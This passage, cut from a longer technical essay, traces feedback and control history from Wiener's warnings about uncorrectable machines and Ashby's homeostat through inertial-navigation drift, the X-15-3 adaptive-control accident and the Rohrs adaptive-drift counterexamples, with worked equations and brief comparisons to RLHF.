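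Wiener also blamed the difference in time scales itself, which is too strong a claim. A thermostat acts within minutes while the householder may change the setpoint once a season, and this works well because a badly chosen setpoint only leaves the room uncomfortable until someone changes it. The danger depends on how much irreversible harm a machine can do between corrections. Wiener's wording allows for this, since he describes an action that is both fast and "irrevocable".

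### The human critic

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener explained why people usually survive badly phrased wishes. They pursue a wish in stages, compare each stage with what they expected, and turn back if the result looks wrong. In ordinary life, "the feedback goes through us". If nobody can inspect a machine until it has reached the final goal, people lose the chance to turn back. Wiener wrote that he would not want to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric feedback unless it had a handle for taking over.

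Failsafe devices help only in part, because engineers can design a harmless failure only for a danger they have recognised. They can make a failing pump empty itself instead of exploding because they already know that pumps can explode.

Wiener proposed putting a person inside the learning process for tasks without a formal criterion of success, such as machine translation. No set of rules defined a good translation, so an expert human translator would act as critic and teach the machine by exercises. The machine might later hold enough of this instruction in memory to manage without the critic, "except perhaps for a refresher course now and then". RLHF has the same structure, with the reward model storing the critics' judgments and the outer loop corresponding to the refresher course.

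Wiener also considered an automatic test in which one machine translates English into Danish, an independent machine translates the Danish back, and a reader checks that the two English texts are equivalent. He called this criterion necessary but perhaps not sufficient. For example, if both machines copied their input unchanged, the returned text would match the original perfectly even though neither machine had translated anything.

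Wiener expected the critic's work to continue indefinitely. A "closed, permanent policy" in a machine for medical diagnosis would sooner or later cause many deaths. Societies, too, must reconsider what they are trying to hold steady, because conditions change. In control terms, someone must review the setpoint as well as the error. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report that year, Wiener applied the point to war games. A computer could meet a formal criterion for winning a war and still destroy everything, if the criterion was only "a formalization of what you want".

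### Samuel's reply and later objections

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* keeps the phrase "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle of the sentence about the genie.

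Samuel's argument is a good answer to the fear that machines will develop wills of their own. It is a much weaker answer to Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which has no will and does exactly what its owner programmed. Wiener's case depends on machines carrying out instructions literally, and Samuel agreed that they do. They disagreed about how well a programmer can foresee the subsidiary intentions. Samuel's own program had won using weights that he had not chosen and that it had found itself.

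Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported Samuel's view at greater length. Samuel said the checkers program won through memory, accuracy and speed, using no information or technique that a person could not know. Machines would one day modify their own rules and design other machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require a still better understanding on people's part. Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception. A machine as complex as the brain, with connections that strengthen with success, might act independently of its makers. Samuel thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Today's language models are networks whose connections change in training, so this exception now deserves more weight than Samuel gave it.

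Burck also described a warning by David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment. Burck replied that business had a safeguard, because a company that surrendered its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. Competition is a feedback loop, but in Wiener's example it corrects the bottle factory by bankrupting the owner, which is slow and expensive.

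Samuel (1981), in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, still saw an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in Wiener's later writing, and judged the fears largely unjustified by events. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, which counts against a prediction of early disaster. It is weaker evidence against Wiener's conditional claim, because most computers of the period did narrow work that people could check and stop. Samuel also objected to blaming computers for human failings, but Wiener had also held people responsible, telling *U.S. News* that it would be "suicide" for them to let machines get the better of them.

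### Ashby's homeostat

Wiener wanted a person to change the machine when its purpose or behaviour turned out wrong. In the 1940s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built the *homeostat*, a machine that changed itself. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) tried to explain how a nervous system could be a mechanism and still produce adaptive behaviour, and the homeostat was a working demonstration of one answer.

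It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose deviation from the centre affected the others. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives Ashby's equation for the deviation x of unit i:

xᵢ″ = h Σ aᵢₖxₖ − jxᵢ′.

The weight aᵢₖ sets the strength and direction of unit k's push on unit i, h scales these pushes, and j is drag. Whether the magnets return to the centre depends on the weights. For a single unit with h and j equal to 1, the equation is x″ = ax − x′. If a = −1, the magnet swings back and settles. If a = +1, the outward push grows as the magnet moves away from the centre, and a magnet released at 1 degree passes 45 degrees in about seven seconds.

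Ashby's *essential variables* are quantities that must stay within limits if the system is to survive, as body temperature must in an animal. In the homeostat they are the deviations of the magnets. According to the blog Strix Research, when a magnet reaches a limit of about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to another of its 25 positions, each with a value taken from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping at regular intervals until the magnet is back within the limit. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The machine stops changing when it reaches a combination that keeps every magnet within limits.

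Ashby called this *ultrastability*. An inner loop returns the magnets to the centre, and a second, slower loop changes the inner loop when the limits are broken. The two loops deal with different disturbances. In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) summarises Ashby's claim that many organisms meet frequent small impulses to their main variables and occasional step changes in their parameters. In the heated room, a gust of wind is a small impulse. Reversing the heater's control wires, so that a cold room turns the heat off, is a step change. Integral action then makes matters worse, because the growing error holds the heater off. An ultrastable controller would keep trying new settings until one reversed the connection again.

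Ashby's design also puts a lower limit on the time between corrections, whereas Wiener's warning concerns the upper limit. If the switch stepped every tenth of a second, it would replace good settings before the magnet had time to return within bounds. If it stepped once a day, the magnet would stay out of bounds for a day after every bad setting. The outer loop must be slow enough for each setting to take effect and fast enough to prevent lasting harm, and with a dangerous plant there may be no speed that satisfies both requirements.

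Random search also becomes slow in large systems. Suppose each unit has an even chance of drawing a suitable setting, and all units must have suitable settings at once. Four units then need 16 trials on average, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated the device in a robot and also found that adding units lengthened the search. Ashby's remedy was a *multistable* system, made of ultrastable parts that adapt largely on their own. If each unit could keep a suitable setting once it had found one, twenty units would need about six trials on average.

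Ashby's homeostat keeps any setting that holds its essential variables within limits and does not search for the best one. Recent proposals for homeostatic goals in AI revive this feature. But the limits never change, so if Ashby had set them wrongly, the machine would have adapted to them just as readily.

### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby asked how many different responses a regulator needs. The heated room is again a simple example. Suppose the outdoor temperature can be 60, 50, 40 or 30°F, and the heater has four settings, which raise the room 5, 15, 25 or 35 degrees above the outdoor temperature. The table gives the room temperature for each combination.

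| Outdoors | +5 | +15 | +25 | +35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60°F | **65** | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| 50°F | 55 | **65** | 75 | 85 |
| 40°F | 45 | 55 | **65** | 75 |
| 30°F | 35 | 45 | 55 | **65** |

A regulator with all four settings can hold the room at 65°F at every outdoor temperature in the table. If only +15 and +35 work, it can limit the room to two temperatures at best, giving 75, 65, 75 and 65°F from the top row down. With one setting, the four outdoor temperatures produce four room temperatures. No column contains the same number twice, so a regulator that gives the same response to two disturbances gets two different outcomes. The number of outcomes is therefore at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

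If *variety* V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances, R for the responses and K for passive buffering. With two heater settings and no buffering, V(E) is at least 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. Thick walls that made 60 and 50°F feel alike indoors, and 40 and 30°F alike, would supply one bit of buffering, and two suitable settings could then hold the room at one temperature. Ashby summed up the law as "only variety can destroy variety".

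The responses must also match the disturbances. A heater with four settings, controlled by an outdoor thermometer that reads only "mild" or "cold", can reliably use at most two of them. Ashby connected this limit to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

An off switch gives Wiener's supervisor only two responses, run and stop, but these can be enough for a machine that can go wrong in many ways, if stopping it is safe. Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes. Stopping can break that assumption, since a stopped bottle factory makes no bottles, whatever was wrong with it. An aircraft in flight can't safely be stopped, so its supervisor needs more responses.

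The law is about the number of different outcomes, not how good they are. A regulator that always holds the room at 95°F leaves as little variety as one that always holds it at 65°F.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title stated its conclusion, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setup, the system is in some state s, the regulator chooses a response r with probabilities that may depend on s, and the two together determine the outcome z. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable. The measure is the entropy

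H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as it becomes more varied.

The proof concerns a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes. Suppose the outdoor temperature is 60°F half the time and 50°F the other half. At 60°F the regulator always adds 5 degrees, giving 65°F. At 50°F it adds either 15 or 5 degrees, with equal probability. The room is then at 65°F three-quarters of the time and 55°F one-quarter of the time, so its temperature has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Always adding 15 degrees at 50°F would keep the room at 65°F and reduce the entropy to zero.

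The same step works in general, because moving probability from a less common outcome to a more common one makes the distribution more uneven and so lowers its entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never produces two different outcomes from the same state. If it uses two responses that lead to the same outcome for the same state, one of them is unnecessary. Removing it gives the simplest optimal regulator, in which the state determines the response, r = h(s).

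Conant and Ashby called this mapping a model. Later writers objected that the word implies much more. A list that pairs each outdoor temperature with a heater setting counts as a model, although it doesn't predict how the weather will change. So does a regulator that ignores the system, if one response suits every state. The "must" in the title applies only to the simplest optimal regulator, because other optimal regulators may choose at random between equivalent responses. The proof also lets the regulator respond to the state itself, whereas real regulators have only sensor readings. Like the law of requisite variety, the theorem doesn't depend on whether outcomes are desirable, so a regulator that reliably produces a terrible outcome counts as good. Francis and Wonham's internal model principle of 1976 is stronger but covers a narrower class of controllers. It requires the model to reproduce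 the process that generates the disturbance.

John Wentworth proposed a repaired version of the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), in which the regulator has only partial data about the system and must store a summary before it learns which of many tasks it will face. Suppose a greenhouse controller collects weather readings by day and decides at night whether to heat. If its only task is to heat when the chance of frost exceeds 50%, it can store a single yes or no, with the same entry for a 70% chance as for a 90% chance. Now suppose it learns only at night which plants it must protect, and hardy ones justify heating only above 80%. It must then distinguish 70% from 90%. Some plant could have a threshold between any two different probabilities, so the controller has to store the probability itself. Wentworth's general result is that, with a rich enough range of tasks,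 the smallest sufficient summary is equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states given the data. This distribution is a model in the ordinary sense, but a regulator with one fixed task, such as a thermostat, does not need one.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues proved that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensors. The model is part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. This is how they explain machines that regulate well with no apparent model inside.

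## Drift without correction in inertial navigation, 1940s to 1970s

Wiener's wartime predictor did not succeed, but Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the same institute, found a simpler way to aim ahead of a moving aircraft. Draper's Mark 14 gunsight used gyroscopes to measure how fast the gun was turning, and the operator estimated the range by eye. Hattis (2019) reports in *How Doc Draper Became the Father of Inertial Guidance* that about 100,000 were made.

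After the war, Draper's laboratory used better gyroscopes for *inertial navigation*, guiding aircraft for hours with no view of the ground or the stars. Accelerometers measure how the craft's velocity changes, gyroscopes measure how it turns, and a computer adds up these changes from a known starting point to find the present position. The method uses no outside signal, so an enemy can't jam it, but no outside measurement corrects its errors as they accumulate. The laboratory's history, *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), compares the growing error to the drift of a clock that someone has to reset from time to time.

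In February 1953 a B-29 bomber carried the laboratory's SPIRE navigator from Massachusetts to Los Angeles. The flight took about 13 hours, according to TIME's *Here to There, Accurately*. When the wind shifted west of Denver, SPIRE and the autopilot changed the heading by almost 35 degrees to hold the course. This was feedback control of the aircraft, but the autopilot relied on SPIRE's calculation of its position, which nothing corrected, so it would have followed a wrong position just as closely. Draper told a symposium the next day that they had been "off a few miles". The design goal was an error below one nautical mile (1.85 km) after ten hours, so this remark is hard to reconcile with Hattis's statement that SPIRE performed to specification.

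### Adding up acceleration twice

The computer adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, and then adds up velocity to get position. For a constant acceleration a, starting from rest,

v = at and s = ½at².

An error in the accelerometer goes through the same two steps. Suppose an accelerometer always reads too high by one thousandth of g, the acceleration due to gravity. This constant error, or *bias*, is b = 0.00981 m/s². If the aircraft is parked on the runway, after one minute the computer has it moving at 0.6 m/s and places it

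½ × 0.00981 × 60² ≈ 18 metres

from its true position. After an hour the false speed is 35 m/s and the position error is 64 kilometres. The time is 60 times longer, so the error is 3,600 times larger.

Random errors that average out to zero also accumulate, though more slowly. According to the US Air Force Academy course text *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, random noise in the velocity causes a position error whose typical size grows with the square root of time. A typical error of 100 metres after one hour would grow to 200 metres after four.

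The figure of 64 kilometres applies to a flat Earth, where "down" is the same direction everywhere. The same bias has a very different effect on a round Earth.

### How gravity limits the horizontal error

An accelerometer cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration, so an inertial navigation system of this period kept its horizontal accelerometers on a level platform. The direction of "level" changes by one degree for every 111 km the craft travels. The system therefore turned the platform at the rate v/R, where v is the computed velocity and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. Engineers call this *Schuler tuning*, after the German engineer Maximilian Schuler, who described the principle in 1923.

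Schuler tuning makes the platform's tilt depend on the position error. If the computed position is 1 km too far east, the platform is level for a place 1 km east of the craft. At the craft's true position it leans by 1/6,371 of a radian, and the east accelerometer picks up 1/6,371 of g in the direction that reduces the error. With x as the position error,

x″ = b − (g/R)x.

At x = 6.4 km, this component of gravity is 0.001 g and exactly cancels the bias. By then the computed velocity is also wrong, so the position error keeps growing to twice that distance before it shrinks again. USAF Test Pilot School's *Navigation Systems* (1988) gives the solution as

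x = (b/ω²)(1 − cos ωt), with ω = √(g/R).

The position error oscillates with a period of 2π√(R/g), or 84.4 minutes. With a bias of 0.001 g, it peaks at 12.7 km after 42 minutes and returns to zero after 84. The textbook *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration* gives a rounder figure, up to 10 km, for a platform that starts one milliradian out of level, which introduces the same 0.001 g error.

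An introduction to inertial navigation from NAWCWPNS, the weapons division of the US Naval Air Warfare Center, states that sensor errors grow as powers of time on a round Earth just as they do on a flat one. The equation above contradicts this for a constant accelerometer bias, because the term in x always pulls the error back. In effect, the real direction of gravity corrects part of the calculation, so this part of the navigator is not entirely open-loop.

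The oscillation can make tests of a navigator misleading. In the example, a test stopped after 42 minutes would measure the largest possible error, and one stopped after 84 minutes would measure almost none. USAFA recommends that drift tests last at least 85 minutes.

### Gyroscope drift and the vertical channel

Gravity does not limit the effect of a drifting gyroscope in the same way. The drift slowly tips the platform, and the accelerometer then picks up some gravity, which the computer adds up as velocity. This false velocity makes the navigator turn the platform back. The two rotations balance only when the false velocity has reached a certain average value. If the gyroscope drifts at a rate δ, the position error is

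x = δR(t − sin(ωt)/ω).

With a drift of 0.01 degrees per hour, the error grows by an average of 1.1 km per hour and swings 0.25 km either side of that trend. After about eleven and a half hours, it exceeds the 12.7 km peak caused by the accelerometer bias.

Because the Earth rotates, some components of gyroscope drift make the latitude and heading errors oscillate every 24 hours around a fixed offset, according to *Introduction to Inertial Navigation*, a chapter of a marine navigation manual. For a drift of 0.01 degrees per hour, the latitude offset can be about 4 km. But drift about an axis parallel to the Earth's axis increases the longitude error without limit. At the same drift rate, that error reaches 2.4 degrees after ten days, or 267 km at the equator.

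Height errors grow fastest in the end. Gravity weakens with height, and the computer has to remove it from the vertical accelerometer's reading. If the computed height is too great, the computer removes too little gravity and treats the remainder as upward acceleration, which raises the computed height further. For a small height error h,

h″ = (2g/R)h.

The vertical equation has a plus sign where the horizontal equation has a minus sign on the term in x, so the error grows instead of being pulled back. The growth is exponential, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 9.5 minutes. The USAF Test Pilot School calculates that an error of 0.1 feet per second in vertical velocity becomes a height error of 670 feet after half an hour and about 15,000 feet after an hour. Aircraft therefore use a barometer to steady the computed height.

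The table gives the errors from these equations. The height column assumes an initial error of 1 metre and no error in vertical velocity.

| Time | 0.001 g bias, flat Earth | 0.001 g bias, Schuler-tuned | Gyroscope drift of 0.01° per hour | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 18 m | 18 m | 2 cm | 1.0 m |
| 10 min | 1.8 km | 1.7 km | 17 m | 1.6 m |
| 42.2 min | 31 km | 12.7 km | 0.8 km | 43 m |
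| 60 min | 64 km | 7.9 km | 1.4 km | 277 m |
| 84.4 min | 126 km | 0 | 1.6 km | 3.6 km |

How an uncorrected error grows therefore depends on the plant as well as on the size of the original fault. The error from a small fault can stay within limits, grow in proportion to time or to the square of time, or grow exponentially. The first few minutes are a poor guide to which will happen, because after ten minutes the two accelerometer columns nearly agree and the height error looks harmless.

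### What better instruments can do

Draper's laboratory spent years reducing the faults at their source. Its engineers floated the gyroscopes in a viscous fluid, which took the load off the bearings. SPIRE's goal of one nautical mile of error in ten hours allowed an average gyroscope drift of only about 0.0017 degrees per hour, or one full turn in almost 25 years, even if the other instruments were perfect.

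The time gained from a better instrument depends on how the error grows. If gyroscope drift falls by a factor of ten, the position error takes about ten times as long to reach a given size. On a flat Earth, the same reduction in accelerometer bias would make it take only 3.2 times as long. Cutting the initial height error to a tenth delays the growth in height error by just 22 minutes, however good the instruments already were. Under Schuler tuning, a smaller accelerometer bias lowers the peak position error in proportion, but the error continues to oscillate.

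Submarines needed to navigate for much longer than a bomber's flight. In sea trials aboard the cargo ship *Alcor*, the laboratory's submarine navigator performed well for up to 108 hours at a stretch but only intermittently over many shorter periods, according to the Draper history. The laboratory responded by working to reduce drift further, but later instruments still drifted. The textbook *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology* gives one nautical mile per hour as a typical drift rate for a commercial aircraft.

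### Blending in an outside fix

Long journeys therefore need a *fix*, a measurement of position from outside the navigator. FEBE, an inertial system that Draper's laboratory tested in 1949, tracked a star or the Sun. Radio stations and, later, satellites also gave fixes. Other outside measurements can help without giving a position. The US CORONA reconnaissance satellites used infrared sensors to find the Earth's horizon and continuously correct their pitch and roll gyroscopes. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, found that magnetometers, which sense the Earth's magnetic field, cut one small navigator's average position error after 60 seconds from over 150 metres to about 5 metres.

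A fix also has errors, so the navigator should not just replace its computed position with the new one. The *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, combines the two according to how uncertain each is. NASA researchers soon adopted it for Apollo, according to Aerospace America. *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position* (Smith, Schmidt and McGee, 1962) applied the theory to a spacecraft flying around the Moon. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) traces the filter's first publicly known application to NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s. A Naval Weapons Center text (1968) taught engineers with little background in Kalman filtering or inertial navigation to combine the two.

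In one dimension the method takes only a few lines. Let P be the variance (the square of the typical error) of the navigator's position, and M the variance of the fix. The filter moves the computed position towards the fix by a fraction

K = P/(P + M),

and the new variance is PM/(P + M). Suppose a ship's navigator puts it 100 km east of port with a typical error of 4 km, and a radio fix puts it at 105 km with a typical error of 3 km. Then P = 16, M = 9 and K = 16/25 = 0.64. The new position is

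100 + 0.64 × 5 = 103.2 km,

and its variance is 16 × 9/25 = 5.76, so its typical error is 2.4 km. The combined estimate is better than either measurement alone.

Drift resumes immediately after the fix. If it adds a random error of typically 3.2 km before the next one, the variance rises by 10.24, from 5.76 back to 16 km². Regular fixes of the same quality don't slow the drift, but they keep the typical error between 2.4 and 4 km. Without them, it would reach about 32 km after a hundred such intervals.

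A full Kalman filter also estimates velocity, tilt and sensor biases. Errors in these estimates cause position errors in known ways, so a position fix can help correct them and slow later drift. *Introduction to Inertial Navigation* advises against taking fixes every 12 hours, because the 24-hour oscillation then has the same size at every fix. If that size is small, repeated fixes barely reduce the oscillation.

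### Why the fix must be independent

The calculation for the ship assumes that the errors in the fix are independent of the navigator's own. If a wiring mistake sent the navigator's computed position back to the filter as if it were a fix, the two positions would always agree. The filter would never make a correction, but its calculated error would shrink with each false fix. If the filter gave each one the radio fix's typical error of 3 km, nine of them would reduce the calculated error from 4 km to just under 1 km, assuming no further drift, while the real error would still be 4 km.

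A milder form of the same problem can occur before a journey begins. NAWCWPNS describes a navigator with its sensors fixed to the vehicle, which finds its tilt at rest by assuming that any horizontal reading comes from gravity. If the accelerometer has a bias of 0.001 g, the computer can interpret the bias as a tilt of one milliradian. The two errors cancel while the vehicle stays on the same heading, so the navigator appears accurate. After a half-turn, they add to 0.002 g. Turning the vehicle around before the alignment ends lets the computer separate the bias from the tilt.

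A ship's inertial navigator damps its 84-minute oscillation by comparing its computed velocity with another measurement, such as the ship's speed through the water. *Introduction to Inertial Navigation* specifies that this source "must be unrelated to the accelerometers and unaffected by gravity". But in a steady current, speed through the water differs from speed over the ground, and the damping loop would pass this error on to the navigator. The manual recommends adding an integrator that estimates the constant difference and removes it. This does not work when the current changes, so the manual advises turning the damping off then.

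Continuous satellite fixes can keep the inertial system closely aligned with satellite navigation. But the crew then cannot see how fast the inertial system drifts by itself, and the manual warns that this can create a false sense of security about how it will perform if the satellite signal is lost.

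## Drift inside controllers that learn, 1957 to the 1990s

A Kalman filter can estimate a navigator's sensor biases while the navigator runs. Similarly, an *adaptive controller* starts with uncertain values for the plant's properties, or for its own settings, and keeps adjusting them in response to measured error. Engineers began building such controllers in the late 1950s, mainly for aircraft whose behaviour varied too much with altitude and speed for one fixed setting to work throughout.

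Suppose a plant multiplies its input u by an unknown number θ, so its output is y = θu. The controller holds an estimate θ̂ and predicts an output of θ̂u. The error and the basic rule for correcting the estimate are

ε = y − θ̂u, dθ̂/dt = γεu.

The estimate changes in proportion to error times input, and the *adaptation gain* γ sets the speed. The derivative of half the squared error with respect to θ̂ is −εu, so the rule moves θ̂ in the direction that reduces the squared error. In the heated room, with an estimated gain of 4, the predicted temperature rise from 2 kilowatts is 8°F. If the temperature rises 10°F, the error is 2 and the estimate goes up. If the heater is off, the error contains no information about the heater's gain, and the estimate doesn't change. Developers fit reward models with the same kind of step, applied to many parameters at once.

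The rule is an integrator because the estimate is a running sum of past products of error and input. The estimate affects the prediction only through the input, so while the input is small, even a badly wrong estimate causes only a small error.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces worked well in dense air but hardly at all near the top of its climb. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three aircraft. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96 flight control system, which adjusted its own gain.

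The MH-96 adjusted its gain in response to oscillation rather than by the error-times-input rule. It multiplied the gap between the desired and measured turning rates by this gain, and a filter picked out any oscillation in the frequency band where engineers expected instability to appear. The gain rose while the oscillation stayed below a threshold and fell when it passed the threshold. This kept the gain about as high as it could be without making the loop unstable. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft.

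On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that one minute after launch an experiment's motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams probably misread the instrument he was flying by, which had two display modes. Ground control told him that the flight was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, which drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

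Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues also judge that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the system when he switched to manual control, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. NASA (2015) likewise describes the control system as one of several contributors. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that the crash was still the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

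Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked whether later theory would have saved the aircraft. Their 2008 conference version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, models the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun, and developed a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller that allowed for saturated actuators, the aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They conclude there that such a controller would have flown every X-15 mission safely. One simulated fault cannot establish that, since the simulation left out the confusing display and the exchange with ground control, and did not reproduce the recovery from the spin.

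The MH-96 failed within seconds, at high gain and with saturated actuators, so the accident is not a case of slow parameter drift. NASA later gave adaptation a smaller role in the Space Launch System rocket. Its fixed-gain controller has an adaptive addition that raises the gain when tracking error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted oscillation appears. In 2013 NASA tested the design on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

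### The Rohrs counterexamples

After the X-15, theorists looked for adaptive rules with proofs of stability, and by 1980 they had several. The proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew an upper limit on the order of the plant's equations and their *relative degree*, which determines how far the output can lag behind a fast input. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no real plant meets these conditions, because every plant has some fast behaviour missing from its model and some disturbance that can't be removed.

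Their test plant was almost the simplest possible. The designer believes that the plant has a gain of 2 and a time constant of one second. The real plant also has a heavily damped response about fifteen times faster:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

in the usual notation where s stands for a rate of change. The controller has two adjustable parameters, a weight a on the setpoint r and a feedback strength g on the reading:

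u = a × r − g × reading.

The adaptive rule changes each parameter in proportion to the error times the signal that parameter multiplies. Here the error is the output of an ideal *reference model* minus the reading. The adaptation gains are 1, and the parameters start at a = 1.14 and g = 0.65, where the loop is stable. The table gives the results from *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985).

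| Setpoint | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within 560 s |
| 0 | Constant 3.0 | Unstable within 1,120 s |

At 16.1 radians per second, the real loop delays a signal by half a cycle, so the correction arrives with the wrong sign and reinforces the oscillation. Adaptation raises the gain at that frequency until the loop becomes unstable. A designer can avoid this by keeping fast signals out of the setpoint.

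The failures at other frequencies are harder to avoid. A disturbance appears both in the error and in the reading that the rule multiplies by the error. The product of two sine waves of the same frequency averages half the product of their amplitudes times the cosine of their phase difference. Unless that cosine is zero, the rule adds this average to the parameter every second, so the parameter drifts even though the disturbance itself averages zero.

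The last row of the table is simple enough to check by hand. With the setpoint at zero, the reading is the output plus 3. At rest the output is −2g times the reading, so

reading = 3/(1 + 2g), dg/dt = reading².

It follows that (1 + 2g)³ grows by 54 every second. The designer's model is stable for any positive g. For the real plant, the cubic condition that Maxwell found for Jenkin's governor becomes

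31 × 259 > 229 + 458g,

which fails once g passes 17. To get there, (1 + 2g)³ must rise from 12 to about 43,000, which takes about 800 seconds. Meanwhile the reading falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1. Judged by its measured error, the controller improves until shortly before it goes unstable.

A disturbance of 0.3 would take 100 times as long, or about 22 hours. Rohrs and colleagues found the same inverse-square relation and stressed that any disturbance that lasts long enough, however small, causes drift that ends in instability. A short test with a small disturbance would therefore not reveal the problem.

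Their conclusions became milder over three years. In 1982 they wrote that instability would occur with high probability. In a draft of the later paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked two researchers for finding errors in the earlier simulations, but still held that the algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted adaptive control where a known stable controller could take over.

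In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant setpoint provides enough information to determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. In Rohrs's plant, the output at rest matches any constant setpoint whenever a − g = 0.5. The pair a = 1.5 and g = 1 meets this condition, and so does a = 17.5 and g = 17. Both pairs fit the data equally well, so a small disturbance can push the parameters along the line between them until the loop becomes unstable.

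### A shrinking error and a growing estimate

One parameter can also drift, even when the disturbance fades away. Let the true value of θ be 2, so that y = 2u + d, and choose

u = (1 + t)^(−1/2), d = (5/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4) − 2(1 + t)^(−1/2).

The terms in (1 + t)^(−1/2) cancel, leaving y = (5/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4). With an adaptation gain of 1 and an initial estimate of 1, the solution is

θ̂ = (1 + t)^(1/4).

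We can check that (1 + t)^(1/4) is a solution. Multiplying it by u gives the prediction, (1 + t)^(−1/4), and subtracting the prediction from y leaves an error of (1/4)(1 + t)^(−1/4). The error times the input is (1/4)(1 + t)^(−3/4), which is the derivative of (1 + t)^(1/4).

| Time | Input u | Disturbance d | Measured error | Estimate (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
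| 15 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 255 | 0.0625 | 0.188 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 10 |

The input, the disturbance and the error all tend to zero, while the estimate grows without limit. At t = 15 the estimate is exactly right. The remaining error of 0.125 comes entirely from the disturbance, but the rule responds by raising the estimate further. The estimate that would make the error zero is y/u, which keeps rising because the input fades faster than the disturbance. This disturbance is contrived to make the algebra work, but the constant disturbance in Rohrs's last simulation is not, and it has a similar effect.

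### Persistent excitation and bursting

If the input stayed at 1 in the same example, the disturbance would do little harm. The estimate would be about 2.1 at t = 9,999 and still approaching 2. With no disturbance and a constant input u, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to e^(−u²t). Most of the correction takes about one second when u = 1 and about 100 seconds when u = 0.1.

Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* if it never stops providing this information. For one parameter, there must be a window length T and a positive number α such that

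∫ u² dt ≥ α

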